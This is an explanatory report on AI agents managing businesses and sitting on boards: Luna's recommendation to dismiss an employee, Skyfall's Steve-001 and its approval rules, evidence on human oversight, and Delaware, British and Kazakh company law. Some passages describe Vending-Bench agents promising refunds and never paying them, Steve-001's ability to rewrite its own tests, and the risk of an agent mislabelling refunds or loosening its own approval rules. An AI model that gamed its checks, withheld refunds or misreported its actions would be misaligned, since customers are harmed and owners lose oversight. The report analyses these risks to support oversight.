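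A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking him to pick it up. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the clerk had much of the real authority over the shop floor because he could see it better than Luna could.

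### A dismissal after 17 late arrivals

Luna wrote an attendance policy soon after the shop opened, but Andon Labs says the staff handbook then mysteriously disappeared from Luna's memory, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Over the following months, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The same employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the employee went anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

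Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways". People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, because Luna thought the news should come in a conversation. Andon Labs published its account on 14 August and said that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human.

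Accounts differ on what Luna had done before then. Stan writes that it had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, whereas Entrepreneur and etailment describe 27 late arrivals and no warning. The warnings may have concerned the snack trips, or Luna may have sent mild reminders that only some reporters counted as warnings. The difference matters to the employee because someone who has heard "no worries" after every late arrival has good reason to think that lateness is allowed.

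Formally, Luna only advised on the decision, since people at the lab had to act on it. Andon Labs also chose when to ask Luna and what to ask. Asking whether someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts is still a good fit comes close to suggesting the answer, and Barmann thought that people had led Luna to it. Andon Labs concedes that Luna "needed a nudge".

But Luna's recommendation did carry some weight. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that this one was warranted. If the lab applies only that test, a recommendation that was merely harsh or mistaken could also have cost someone a job. The fairest description seems to be that Andon Labs decided to consider a dismissal, Luna proposed it and Andon Labs approved it. (Whether the law would count that as an automated dismissal is a separate question, for the section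 on company law.)

Andon Labs replayed the case on seven leading models, but it could learn more about Luna's own judgement by varying the case. If Luna recommended dismissal from the same record without the lab's question, the decision would look much more like its own. If Luna also recommended parting ways with a punctual employee when the lab asked about their fit, the question would be the main cause of the recommendation.

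Luna was quicker to hire a replacement. It recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview. It also remained lenient about lateness. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna, by then running on Fable 5, logged "no issue".

Lateness was a small part of the shop's losses. At $130 in sales over an eight-hour day, opening 91 minutes late costs about $25 in revenue. A busy shop would lose far more, as would a shop where punctual employees began to copy their late colleague.

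### Rules outside the agent's memory

Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. Human managers also forget rules, but somebody usually reminds them. Luna's employees had little reason to do so, because they benefited when Luna lost track of the attendance policy.

Andon Labs could solve most of this problem with ordinary software, though a newer model might also retain more. The harness could add the handbook to Luna's instructions every morning instead of relying on Luna to search for the rules. A rota program could count late arrivals and alert Luna after the third, and it could block leave that would empty a shift until somebody agreed to cover it. In Stockholm, showing a list of the kitchen's equipment and recent orders beside every new order would probably have prevented the purchase of the eggs and some of the napkins.

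These programs would make sure the facts reach whoever decides whom to dismiss or what to sell, without making those decisions themselves. They would also protect employees, who could see the rule and their own record before anyone discussed their jobs.

### Research or publicity

Key4biz's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs says it expects agents to run businesses whether or not the lab takes part, and would rather be there watching every interaction. Petersson told Inc. magazine that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. This concern is a serious reason to study an AI manager while the employees still have a human employer. The lab guarantees their pay, and said at the launch that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

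Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for the start-up behind it. The criticism has some merit, because Andon Labs benefits from headlines about AI bosses, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, its platform for handing companies over to agents. SFGate's reporter added that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions and that the experiment wasn't set up to produce proper results. The first complaint is true of the dismissal but apparently not of the stock orders.

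The second question is harder to answer. There is no similar shop nearby with a human manager to compare it with, and many people would also lose money selling candles at that rent. Publicity also makes the results harder to interpret, because some customers come to see the AI, but this should have raised sales, so it can't explain why they were so low. The records of what Luna told its staff and what it forgot are more useful than the profit figure, because they show specific failures that another firm could prevent.

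Petersson told The New York Times that the shop proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control, but he also expects AI to run whole companies and employ people in future, according to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*. These views are compatible if models improve quickly. Andon Labs plans to keep the shop open until its three-year lease ends in 2029. At the rate of its first five months, Luna's account will be empty by about May 2027.

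## Skyfall's acquired companies and the rules for human approval

Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco and Toronto, buys small companies and hands them over to its software. These companies already have customers, whereas Luna and Mona had to find customers for new businesses. A person still approves the most important decisions, so the arrangement depends on which decisions reach that person and whether she can recognise a bad one.

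### From one company to three

Two of Skyfall's three founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, previously started Maluuba, a deep-learning company that Microsoft bought in 2017. On 20 July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small subscription software company for up to $1 million and try to double its revenue within six months. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems, open bank accounts and file tax and regulatory papers. The AI would do the rest, including pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Pasupalak said the company would have at most five workers, who would get a "generous departure package", according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026).

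By 9 November Skyfall had bought three businesses, and it introduced Steve-001, the software that runs them, as the world's first AI chief executive. People now had a larger role than in the July plan. Skyfall says a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. But in the same announcement, it offers $2 million to buy five more start-ups that will run "100% autonomously". Skyfall's own staff seem to choose which companies to buy, so this kind of expansion remains a human decision, as it was at Zillow.

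### A business written as code

Skyfall's founders doubt that a language model alone can run a company. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), people did several times better than the leading language-model agents in Mini Amusement Parks, the founders' simulated theme-park business. Steve therefore combines a team of specialist agents with what Skyfall calls a code world model, a program that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. This model is closer to an elaborate spreadsheet that Steve can rewrite than to the world models BetaKit describes, which are trained on physical and spatial data.

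Skyfall gives the example of a cheap advertising campaign that brings many visitors but few buyers. Suppose $1,000 buys either 2,000 visitors, of whom 0.2% subscribe, or 250 better-targeted visitors, of whom 4% subscribe. The first campaign produces 4 new customers and the second produces 10. If a subscription costs $30 a month and 5% of customers leave each month, each customer brings in an average of $600 (30 ÷ 0.05), so the campaigns are worth $2,400 and $6,000 in revenue. If 15% leave each month, a customer is worth only $200, and the first campaign loses money. If the program's estimate of how many customers leave is wrong, it can give bad advice even when its arithmetic is correct.

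Each proposal can carry a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level. Steve later compares the forecast with the result and adjusts the model. This is sensible, and few human managers keep such a record. But small businesses produce noisy results. If the second campaign does bring in 10 customers on average, it will still bring in 6 or fewer about one time in eight. Steve might then change an estimate that was right. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring several results in the same direction before the model changes.

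Steve can also rewrite its own harness, including its code, instructions, tests and the way its agents divide up work. Skyfall calls this recursive self-improvement. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing each other the job of putting the new version online, which one of them didn't have the access to do. Steve then changed its harness so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree. In another case, it tried several versions of its customer emails and rewrote its instructions to match the ones that did best.

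Both changes sound useful, and the first resembles the procedures that improved Anthropic's shop. But letting Steve change the tests that check its work is risky. Suppose a test rejects emails that promise features the product doesn't have, and such emails sell well. A system that looks for what limits sales could easily identify the test as the problem. Skyfall says the owner's rules govern all such changes. A cautious owner would keep the tests for honesty and legality where Steve can't edit them.

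### Growth of 127.7%, and what might explain it

Stanciuc reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it. Steve had been running the third for only a week. Skyfall announced the first business's growth as "2.3x", which matches because a 127.7% increase brings revenue to 2.277 times its starting level. By that figure, the business has already passed the July target.

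Skyfall measures the growth "over the last quarter", but says that Steve had run the business for "over two months". If the quarter means three months, some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

Skyfall also doesn't give the starting revenue in dollars. If the business started at $1,000 a month, revenue rose to $2,277, and one new corporate customer could account for the whole increase. If it started at $50,000 a month, revenue rose to $113,850, which would probably have required hundreds of new subscribers. The size of the increase could also depend on how the firm counts advance payments. Ten customers who each pay $1,200 in advance for a year add $12,000 to revenue in the month they pay, but only $1,000 a month if the firm spreads the payments over the year.

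Even a large, correctly counted increase in revenue might not last or be profitable. If Steve doubled the price, revenue could nearly double at first, then fall over the following year as customers who disliked the new price left. If it spent $2,000 a month on advertising to earn an extra $1,277, the owner would lose money even though the business grew. Skyfall's announcement includes no figures for profit or model costs. In Luna's shop, model fees were about as large as sales.

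Skyfall says that revenue at the declining business has "stabilized" after five years of steady decline and that new customers are arriving. The 3% shortfall is consistent with this, since revenue could have dropped after the purchase and then levelled off, but the old decline might also have produced it. A business that shrinks by 17% a year loses about 3% in two months. If this one had been losing 50% a year, it would have lost about 11% in that time, so a 3% fall would be an improvement. Skyfall could show which happened by publishing monthly revenue for the year before the purchase and each month since.

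That still wouldn't show what Steve caused. Skyfall chose these companies, and buyers look for neglected ones, where the owner has stopped advertising or never raised the price. Any energetic new manager might have improved them. A fairer test would be for Skyfall to buy six similar companies, randomly assign three to Steve, and give the other three to human managers with the same budget. A test that small could detect only a large difference, but it would still be better evidence than the growth of one company.

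Skyfall could get stronger evidence more easily by checking Steve's forecasts. If Steve attached 80% confidence to 100 forecasts, about 80 should have come true. Steve could also test whether its actions caused the results by showing a new price or email to a random half of customers and comparing them with the rest. Neither test would require Skyfall to reveal a company's name or revenue.

In July the company promised regular public updates. In November it said it planned to open a dashboard for each business alongside the launch, showing goals, figures, decisions and changes to the harness, but that day it still described the dashboards as forthcoming. The businesses will also appear under invented names, which protects them from pranksters but prevents outsiders from checking the figures with customers.

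Andon Labs has been more open about its results, which are less flattering. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* tracks real online businesses that AI models thought up themselves, and links to their websites. In one set of figures, 15 businesses, including a printer of funeral programmes and a Christmas service called Santa Picked Up, had made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, and none had made a profit. Skyfall's companies came with a working product and paying customers, so Steve has not had to start a business from scratch, which is where these models did worst.

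A columnist for the workplace publication UNLEASH (2026) gave Skyfall's experiment "a decent chance" of working, but thought success would only show that running a small software company had been "mostly administration all along". The columnist has a point, but owners spend a great deal of time and money on administration, so software that did it well would be valuable even if it did not lead people.

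### Run, notify, ask or block

Before Steve carries out an action, a policy engine checks the decision against an ordered list of rules. It looks at the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. Depending on the rules, the action runs automatically, runs with a notification to the owner, requires approval, or is blocked.

In Skyfall's example, the owner lets Steve pay refunds of up to $30 on its own, so a customer who asks for $25 gets it at once, but one who asks for $45 has to wait for the owner's approval. The owner might also ask to be told about every refund over $20 after Steve has paid it, and block any refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase.

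Notifying the owner helps only if she can still do something about the action. She can reverse a website change an hour later but can't easily take back a refund. Blocking is the most useful outcome against manipulation, because forged documents like those in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom have no effect on a program that doesn't read messages.

The protection depends on the rules engine receiving accurate facts. If the agent itself enters the type of decision, it could record a $100 refund as a "goodwill credit", perhaps by mistake, and the refund rule would not apply. The engine should take the amount and the recipient from the payment system. The order of the rules also matters. Suppose one rule allows refunds of up to $30, and a later one requires approval if the customer has already had three that month. If the engine stops at the first rule that matches, as many firewalls do,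 a customer can collect $30 every day and the later rule will never apply.

Skyfall adds that some rules are "learnt over time". It says the owner stays in charge of permissions, but doesn't say whether she has to approve each new rule. If she has approved fifty refunds of $40 in a row, Steve might adopt a rule that such refunds don't need her approval, even though she may have approved them without looking. Letting Steve tighten the rules on its own, but never loosen them, would prevent this.

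### What a limit on size misses

A $30 limit on each refund does not limit the total. If word spreads that the company refunds anyone who complains, Steve could pay out $4,500 overnight in 150 refunds of $30 each, without any of them reaching the owner for approval. The limit also doesn't cover decisions that involve no spending, which include some of the most harmful ones.

| Decision | Money paid out | Limit that would catch it |
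|---|---|---|
| 150 refunds of $30 in one night | $4,500 | Approval once refunds pass $300 in a day |
| Price cut from $30 to $20 for 1,000 subscribers | None | Approval for changes affecting over 2% of monthly revenue |
| Deletion of customers' stored files | None | Approval for anything that can't be undone |
| Refusal of a $25 refund that a customer is owed | None | A person checks a sample of refusals |

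The price cut reduces revenue by $10,000 a month, more than three hundred times the refund limit, but that limit doesn't cover price cuts. The $80 purchase limit on the newsroom's vending machine didn't cover them either.

The deleted files show why whether an action can be undone matters more than how much it costs. An owner can let Steve start a $500 advertising campaign with little worry if she can stop it after $50. An email to 5,000 customers costs almost nothing, but nobody can unsend it. She should probably review the email before it goes out but let the campaign start without her approval.

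A limit on refunds also protects only against refunding too much. An agent with a revenue target has a reason to refuse refunds, and several agents in Vending-Bench promised refunds and never paid them. A refusal harms the customer but looks like a saving in the accounts, so the owner will find it only if she checks for it.

Limits on total exposure guard against decisions that are harmless individually but costly together. These limits should count commitments as well as payments. Zillow, for example, lost heavily on houses it had agreed to buy but not yet bought. The limits should also apply to the combined total for all businesses that use the same software. If Steve learns a bad refund habit and applies it at eight companies, a cap of $300 a day at each one still allows a loss of $2,400 a day.

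### Two hours a day, or twenty

The time needed for approvals grows with the number of businesses. Suppose Steve makes 400 decisions a day at one company and sends 5% of them, or 20, to the owner. If she spends six minutes on each, approvals take her two hours a day. With ten such companies, she would receive 200 decisions a day, which would take 20 hours to review and require two and a half people working full days.

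Skyfall plans to have eight companies, which at the same rates would need 16 hours of review a day. A reviewer with two hours a day for all eight would have 45 seconds per decision, barely enough to read a request and not enough to check whether a customer's complaint is true. To restore six minutes per decision, Skyfall would have to cut the share of decisions sent for approval from 5% to about 0.6%.

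Whether this is worth paying for depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If one of the 20 daily decisions is a mistake that would cost $500, and her time costs $50 an hour, the two hours cost $100. She has to catch at least one such mistake in five to earn back her pay. (This ignores good proposals that she wrongly refuses, and the cost of keeping customers waiting.)

Better limits can reduce the load. If half of the requests are for refunds between $30 and $50, the owner could let Steve pay them and rely on a daily cap. She could then spend twelve minutes on each of the ten remaining requests in the same two hours. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' advice to leave people only the uncertain cases.

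The 380 decisions she never sees also need some attention. Checking five of them at random each day takes half an hour and covers 110 in a month of 22 working days. If 1% of Steve's automatic decisions are wrong, she will probably come across about one that month. These checks won't stop individual errors, but they would quickly reveal a rise in the error rate to 10%.

### How often approvers catch mistakes

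The evidence on human reviewers is mostly discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

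The radiologists saw the full image, but an owner approving a refund often sees only Steve's summary of the complaint, so she may do worse. On the other hand, she may know the customer.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. If this holds for business, human approval will help most with decisions that owners understand better than Steve, such as how to treat a loyal customer, and may do harm in routine pricing.

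People also change how they supervise as they get used to a system. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let the programming agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. That may be an efficient way to supervise code, which a programmer can test and undo, but it would be a poor one for emails to customers.

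Earlier cases are consistent with the more pessimistic evidence. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop, approved about 90% of requests, and the weaker business owners in Kenya followed suggestions that seem to have hurt them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the requirement therefore does harm. In his view, it reassures the public about software that may not deserve trust, and lets the agency and the supplier blame the employee who signed off. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the software is suitable and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works.

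His argument concerns governments, whose citizens can't take their business elsewhere. A company that approves bad price cuts loses its own money, so it has a better reason to find out whether its approvals work. It has much less reason when the losses fall on customers or employees. Suleman, Skyfall's technology chief, has said that people "should always remain responsible in some capacity". UNLEASH's columnist asks what capacity that would be, and warns against an arrangement in which the machine decides and a person takes the consequences. A reviewer with 45 seconds for each decision is in roughly that position. (Who is legally responsible is a matter for the next section.)

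Green's demand for evidence is easy to apply to a business. Skyfall could add one deliberately bad proposal a day to the owner's queue and block it from taking effect if she approves it. If she caught 8 in 20 working days, her true catch rate would probably be between 20% and 60%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the roughly 90% that people might like to assume. The owner should know about the test, partly because that's fairer to her and partly because it gives her something to look for.

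### The proposals an owner refuses

A reviewer may also fail to learn whether the software is better than she is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker, such as a doctor, who repeatedly gets advice from a machine about whether to act, for instance by ordering a biopsy. The biopsy result shows whether the machine was right, but if she doesn't order one, she may never find out. Each case is important, so she does what seems best for that patient and doesn't experiment.

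Her experience then comes only from the cases in which she acted. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she can remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever giving up on it. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. More cases don't necessarily help, because her choices determine which results she sees.

The same thing can happen to Steve's owner. Suppose Steve proposes 100 changes to a product. She approves 60, of which 45 work, and refuses 40. Her records show a 75% success rate for the changes she approved, but not how many of the 40 would have worked. If 30 would have, which is also 75%, her refusals were no better than chance and the company missed 30 improvements. If only 4 would have, she saved it from 36 mistakes.

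She can find out by letting Steve carry out 10 of the refused proposals, chosen at random from those that are cheap and easy to undo. If 7 or 8 of them work, she should approve more, but if only 1 does, her judgement is worth the time it takes. The car-parts retailer tested its merchants' overrides the same way, on a larger scale. The test won't work for large or irreversible decisions, since nobody would let a refused acquisition go ahead as an experiment, so the owner may never know whether she was right to refuse those.

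### Monitoring instead of approval

Andon Labs, which runs Luna and Mona, has less faith in human approval. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". On 14 September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets outsiders have agents run a company for them. The agents get email, a phone line, a web browser, a secure place to run programs, and access to banking.

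A Pion user sets a general direction. An agent called Andonos makes sure the other agents follow it and sends the user updates, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The user can step in at any level but doesn't have to, whereas Steve's owner has to answer before certain actions can go ahead. Andon Labs acknowledges the risks of uncontrolled autonomous companies and calls automated monitoring its top priority, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a report on the French site Developpez.com.

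A monitoring program can read every message an agent sends, at any hour. It might also notice something nobody expected, such as an agent lying to a supplier in an otherwise ordinary email, whereas approval rules cover only the decisions somebody thought of in advance. In 2025, Andon Labs was already monitoring its vending machines for two kinds of problem, which it called capabilities and misbehaviour.

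A monitor that raises an alarm after an action can't recover a payment or unsend an email. Someone also has to check each alarm, so people still have actions to review. If a monitor checks 4,000 actions a day across ten companies and wrongly flags 1% of them, a person has 40 false alarms to check each day. At six minutes each, they take four hours.

Andonos's user hears about the business mainly through an agent, as Seymour Cash did through Claudius. If Andonos misunderstands a problem or leaves it out of an update, a user who has accepted the offer not to intervene is unlikely to notice. The user should at least get the bank balance and records of complaints and refunds directly from the systems that hold them.

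Pion's record so far gives little reason to hand over a company without checks. iXBT reports the projects running on it still lose money. That probably refers to the shop and the café more than to the vending machines, since the French report says the best models were running Andon's machine at Anthropic at a profit by late 2025.

Approval and monitoring suit different decisions, and official guidance has begun to combine them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do.

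The framework would place human approval at chosen checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments. Unusual behaviour would also be a reason to call in a person. An owner who followed the framework would go beyond Skyfall's $30 example and require approval for the mass email and the deleted files, whatever they cost. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends regular checks that human oversight works, which is close to what Green wants from governments.

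The guidance lets each firm decide how many approvals one person handles, so a company could follow it in good faith, require approval at all the right checkpoints, and still give one person 160 approvals a day.

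## AI in the boardroom and what company law allows

An owner who approves Steve-001's proposals without reading them mostly risks her own money, but the directors of a company with outside shareholders manage other people's money. In most countries, directors stay legally responsible for how the company runs even when they delegate decisions to an employee or a program. Three organisations have nevertheless announced that an AI system had a place in the boardroom.

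### An algorithm and an observer

In 2014, the Hong Kong venture capital fund Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed VITAL, a machine-learning program, to its board. VITAL studied the financing of life-science companies to predict which would make good investments. The fund's release, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member*, said the software could make investment recommendations, while Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on whether to invest in particular companies. A senior partner then clarified that no computer would be sitting in the boardroom, according to ITBusiness.ca.

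Directors of Hong Kong companies must be people or, in some cases, other companies, so VITAL, a program, can't have held the legal office of director. If it had a vote, the human directors had only promised to count its recommendation, and they could have withdrawn that promise at any time. Such a promise can still give software real authority, for instance if the partners agree never to invest against its advice. The fund's spokesman told Business Insider that the goal was to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision-maker. The program had fallen out of use by 2019.

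Aiden Insight is easier to classify. The Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) created the position of AI observer for it in February 2024, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office described the position as non-voting. An observer may attend and speak, but directors don't have to follow its advice. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) nevertheless called Aiden the first AI board member in the Middle East. Aiden's work includes risk assessment and compliance monitoring, according to Fortune (2024). IHC reported that Aiden presented an analysis of decades of business data at its first meeting, on 6 May 2024. A 2025 version recommended watching the group's exposure to technology and energy markets, according to IHC (2025).

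By the definition used for Steve and Luna, IHC has delegated nothing to Aiden. A more ordinary concern is whether Aiden is independent of IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The technology company G42 developed Aiden with Microsoft, and Fortune notes that Sheikh Tahnoon controls the business empire that includes both G42 and IHC. A board that wanted an independent check on its chairman would normally look outside his other companies.

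### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced software called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected it from 26 September 2025. SKAI was due to join its first meeting under a testing regime, according to Khodjayev's *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (2025).

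The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI alongside the prime minister and shows that it attended six of the seven meetings held after its election. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that each meeting has three to seven items and that SKAI gives an opinion on each and votes on that basis. He said it had voted for nearly all of them, as had the other directors.

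Nobody can tell from that record whether SKAI influenced anyone. If the humans read its opinions before voting, they may have followed them, or they may have supported routine proposals they would have approved anyway. The fund could find out by collecting the human votes on some items before showing anyone SKAI's opinion. It could also publish the few items that SKAI didn't support. For meetings held in person, Kazakh law already requires the minutes to record how each director voted.

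SKAI's legal status is doubtful because Article 54 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies* allows only individuals to be directors. Yersain Ospanov, a lawyer who examined the problem for investors, reports in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that the fund replied to an association of minority shareholders by citing the special law that governs it. Under that law, the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov answers that this determines who chooses the directors but not who may be one, so the general rule still applies. His reading seems better, since the fund itself accepts in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* that its criteria for choosing directors follow the joint-stock company law.

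The fund has also described SKAI's role inconsistently. Ospanov writes that it notified the Kazakh stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. In its later account of the board, the fund gives that title only to four humans and calls SKAI a member. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI on the board in August 2026.

The board has seven human directors and SKAI, whose disputed vote could decide a close question. If the humans split four to three in favour of a proposal, it passes without SKAI. If SKAI's vote counts and is cast against, the result is a four–four tie, which the chairman may or may not have the power to break. SKAI could also affect whether a meeting is valid, because the law requires at least half the directors to attend. Three humans and SKAI would be enough if SKAI counts as a director (four of eight), but not if it doesn't (three of seven).

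Ospanov also asks who signs SKAI's ballot when directors vote without meeting, since a director may not transfer his functions to anyone else. The fund has probably faced this question already. It held only five in-person meetings in 2025, so at least two of the seven after SKAI's election were by ballot, and SKAI took part in at least one of those ballots.

The chance of a lawsuit nevertheless looks small. Under Article 58, a director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it if the board broke the rules, and so can a shareholder whose interests the decision harmed. The only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI, and the votes reported so far were nearly unanimous. Ospanov still advises investors to get written assurances that the fund will compensate them if a court cancels a decision because of SKAI, since asking takes little effort.

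SKAI also cannot bear the personal responsibility that the law places on a director. Investigators can detain and question a human director. Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's investigators did so in November 2026 with Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive and a director, on suspicion of corruption. Investigators could read SKAI's records, but it could not pay damages or lose a career.

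### What a Delaware board may hand over

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose General Corporation Law is stricter about who may be a director than about what directors may delegate. Section 141(a) requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, which allows directors to leave nearly all daily decisions to others. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware company couldn't elect SKAI as a director. The law has no such explicit rule for officers such as the chief executive, though it refers to the holder of an office as a "person".

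Directors can't give away their authority altogether. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder complained that a board had done so by promising its chief executive a large payment if it interfered unreasonably with his management. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the complaint because an informed board may make a bargain that limits its later choices, but it accepted that directors can't abandon their core duties. Letting an AI agent place orders is well within this limit, but a board might exceed it by signing a contract under which switching the agent off would bankrupt the company.

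Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An expert must be a person, and directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence. It is unclear whether a program's own opinion could count as an expert's, so a board is on firmer ground if an officer has tested the agent and reports on its accuracy than if directors rely on the agent's advice alone. The officer's report counts even though software supplied most of the figures.

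Directors must also monitor the company. This is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law on payments to doctors. Delaware's courts now hold directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith, not just poor supervision.

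In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholders' claim to proceed after listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the product's safety was essential to the company's survival. The RetailBench models' preference for the cheapest supplier would be dangerous in such a business. A food company that lets an agent choose suppliers needs a way for contamination reports to reach directors without going through the agent.

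The duty protects shareholders much less against ordinary commercial mistakes. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger in the bank's subprime mortgage investments. He distinguished failing to monitor illegal conduct from failing to foresee a business risk. The ruling wouldn't bind a court in Washington State, where Zillow is incorporated, but by the same reasoning Zillow's directors would probably not have been liable simply for letting the company buy too many houses.

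### Independent judgement in the United Kingdom

The Companies Act 2006 requires every British company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Section 173 requires each director to exercise independent judgement. A director may take advice from software, and may keep to an agreement the company has properly made that restricts her later choices. But she breaches this duty if she votes for whatever the software recommends without considering it. If IHC were a British company, its directors could take advice from Aiden as long as they sometimes asked why it might be wrong.

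Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director must show the competence reasonably expected of anyone in her position, and also any greater skill she actually has. A former software engineer on a retailer's board therefore can't claim that she understood the AI agent no better than her colleagues did. Her colleagues must still meet the general standard, so they can't use ignorance of computers as a defence.

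The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million. His superiors had accepted large reported profits from what they thought was low-risk trading, without understanding how it could produce them. In the disqualification case that followed, the High Court held that directors may delegate but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise the people they rely on. A board whose AI stocking agent suddenly doubles its reported profit should likewise find out how, since the agent may be cutting food quality or refusing refunds the company owes.

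British law also differs from Delaware's on damages. Delaware companies can, and usually do, adopt a clause that spares directors from paying for mere carelessness. Section 232 of the British act makes such clauses void, though the company can insure its directors. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf need a court's permission, so careless British directors still seldom pay.

### A dropped product line and 50 new stores

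In most companies the board doesn't choose individual products. Directors can authorise managers to choose the product range, and the managers can let an AI agent drop slow sellers. The exceptions are products that the company depends on or that carry a legal risk, such as Blue Bell's ice cream or the only wheelchair ramp a hardware chain sells. The board should decide which products are exceptions, because an instruction to maximise profit doesn't require an agent to identify them.

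Opening fifty new stores would normally need the board's approval because of the money involved. Directors could approve the plan and a budget, then let the AI agent find sites and propose leases for a person to sign. Some countries may require directors to do more. In Kazakhstan, for example, only the board can decide to open or close branches, and it can't delegate that decision to management. If a store counted as a branch, an agent could only advise the board on whether to open it.

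| The board must | Dropping a product line | Opening 50 stores |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Which products the agent may drop, and how much revenue it may remove in a month | The budget, the total lease commitment and the number of sites under way at once |
| Record | The data, software version and forecast, and the name of the manager in charge | The same for each site, with the board's own reasons for approving the plan |
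| Watch | Lost customers, complaints and broken supply contracts | Early sales against forecast, and unpaid lease obligations |
| Be able to reverse | The supplier's terms, which the company keeps open for a few months | The leases, through break clauses and signing in batches |

None of these laws contains such a list. It is a practical way to satisfy duties that the statutes express very generally.

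The authorisation matters most for the stores. At the error rate and costs in the earlier invented example, 50 openings chosen by software would produce 17 or 18 bad stores and an expected loss of $35 million, or $7 million if every lease had a break clause. But the software could misjudge all 50 sites for the same reason, which would cost $100 million without the clauses or $20 million with them. Directors who approve the plan knowing only the expected loss can't tell whether the company would survive the worst case.

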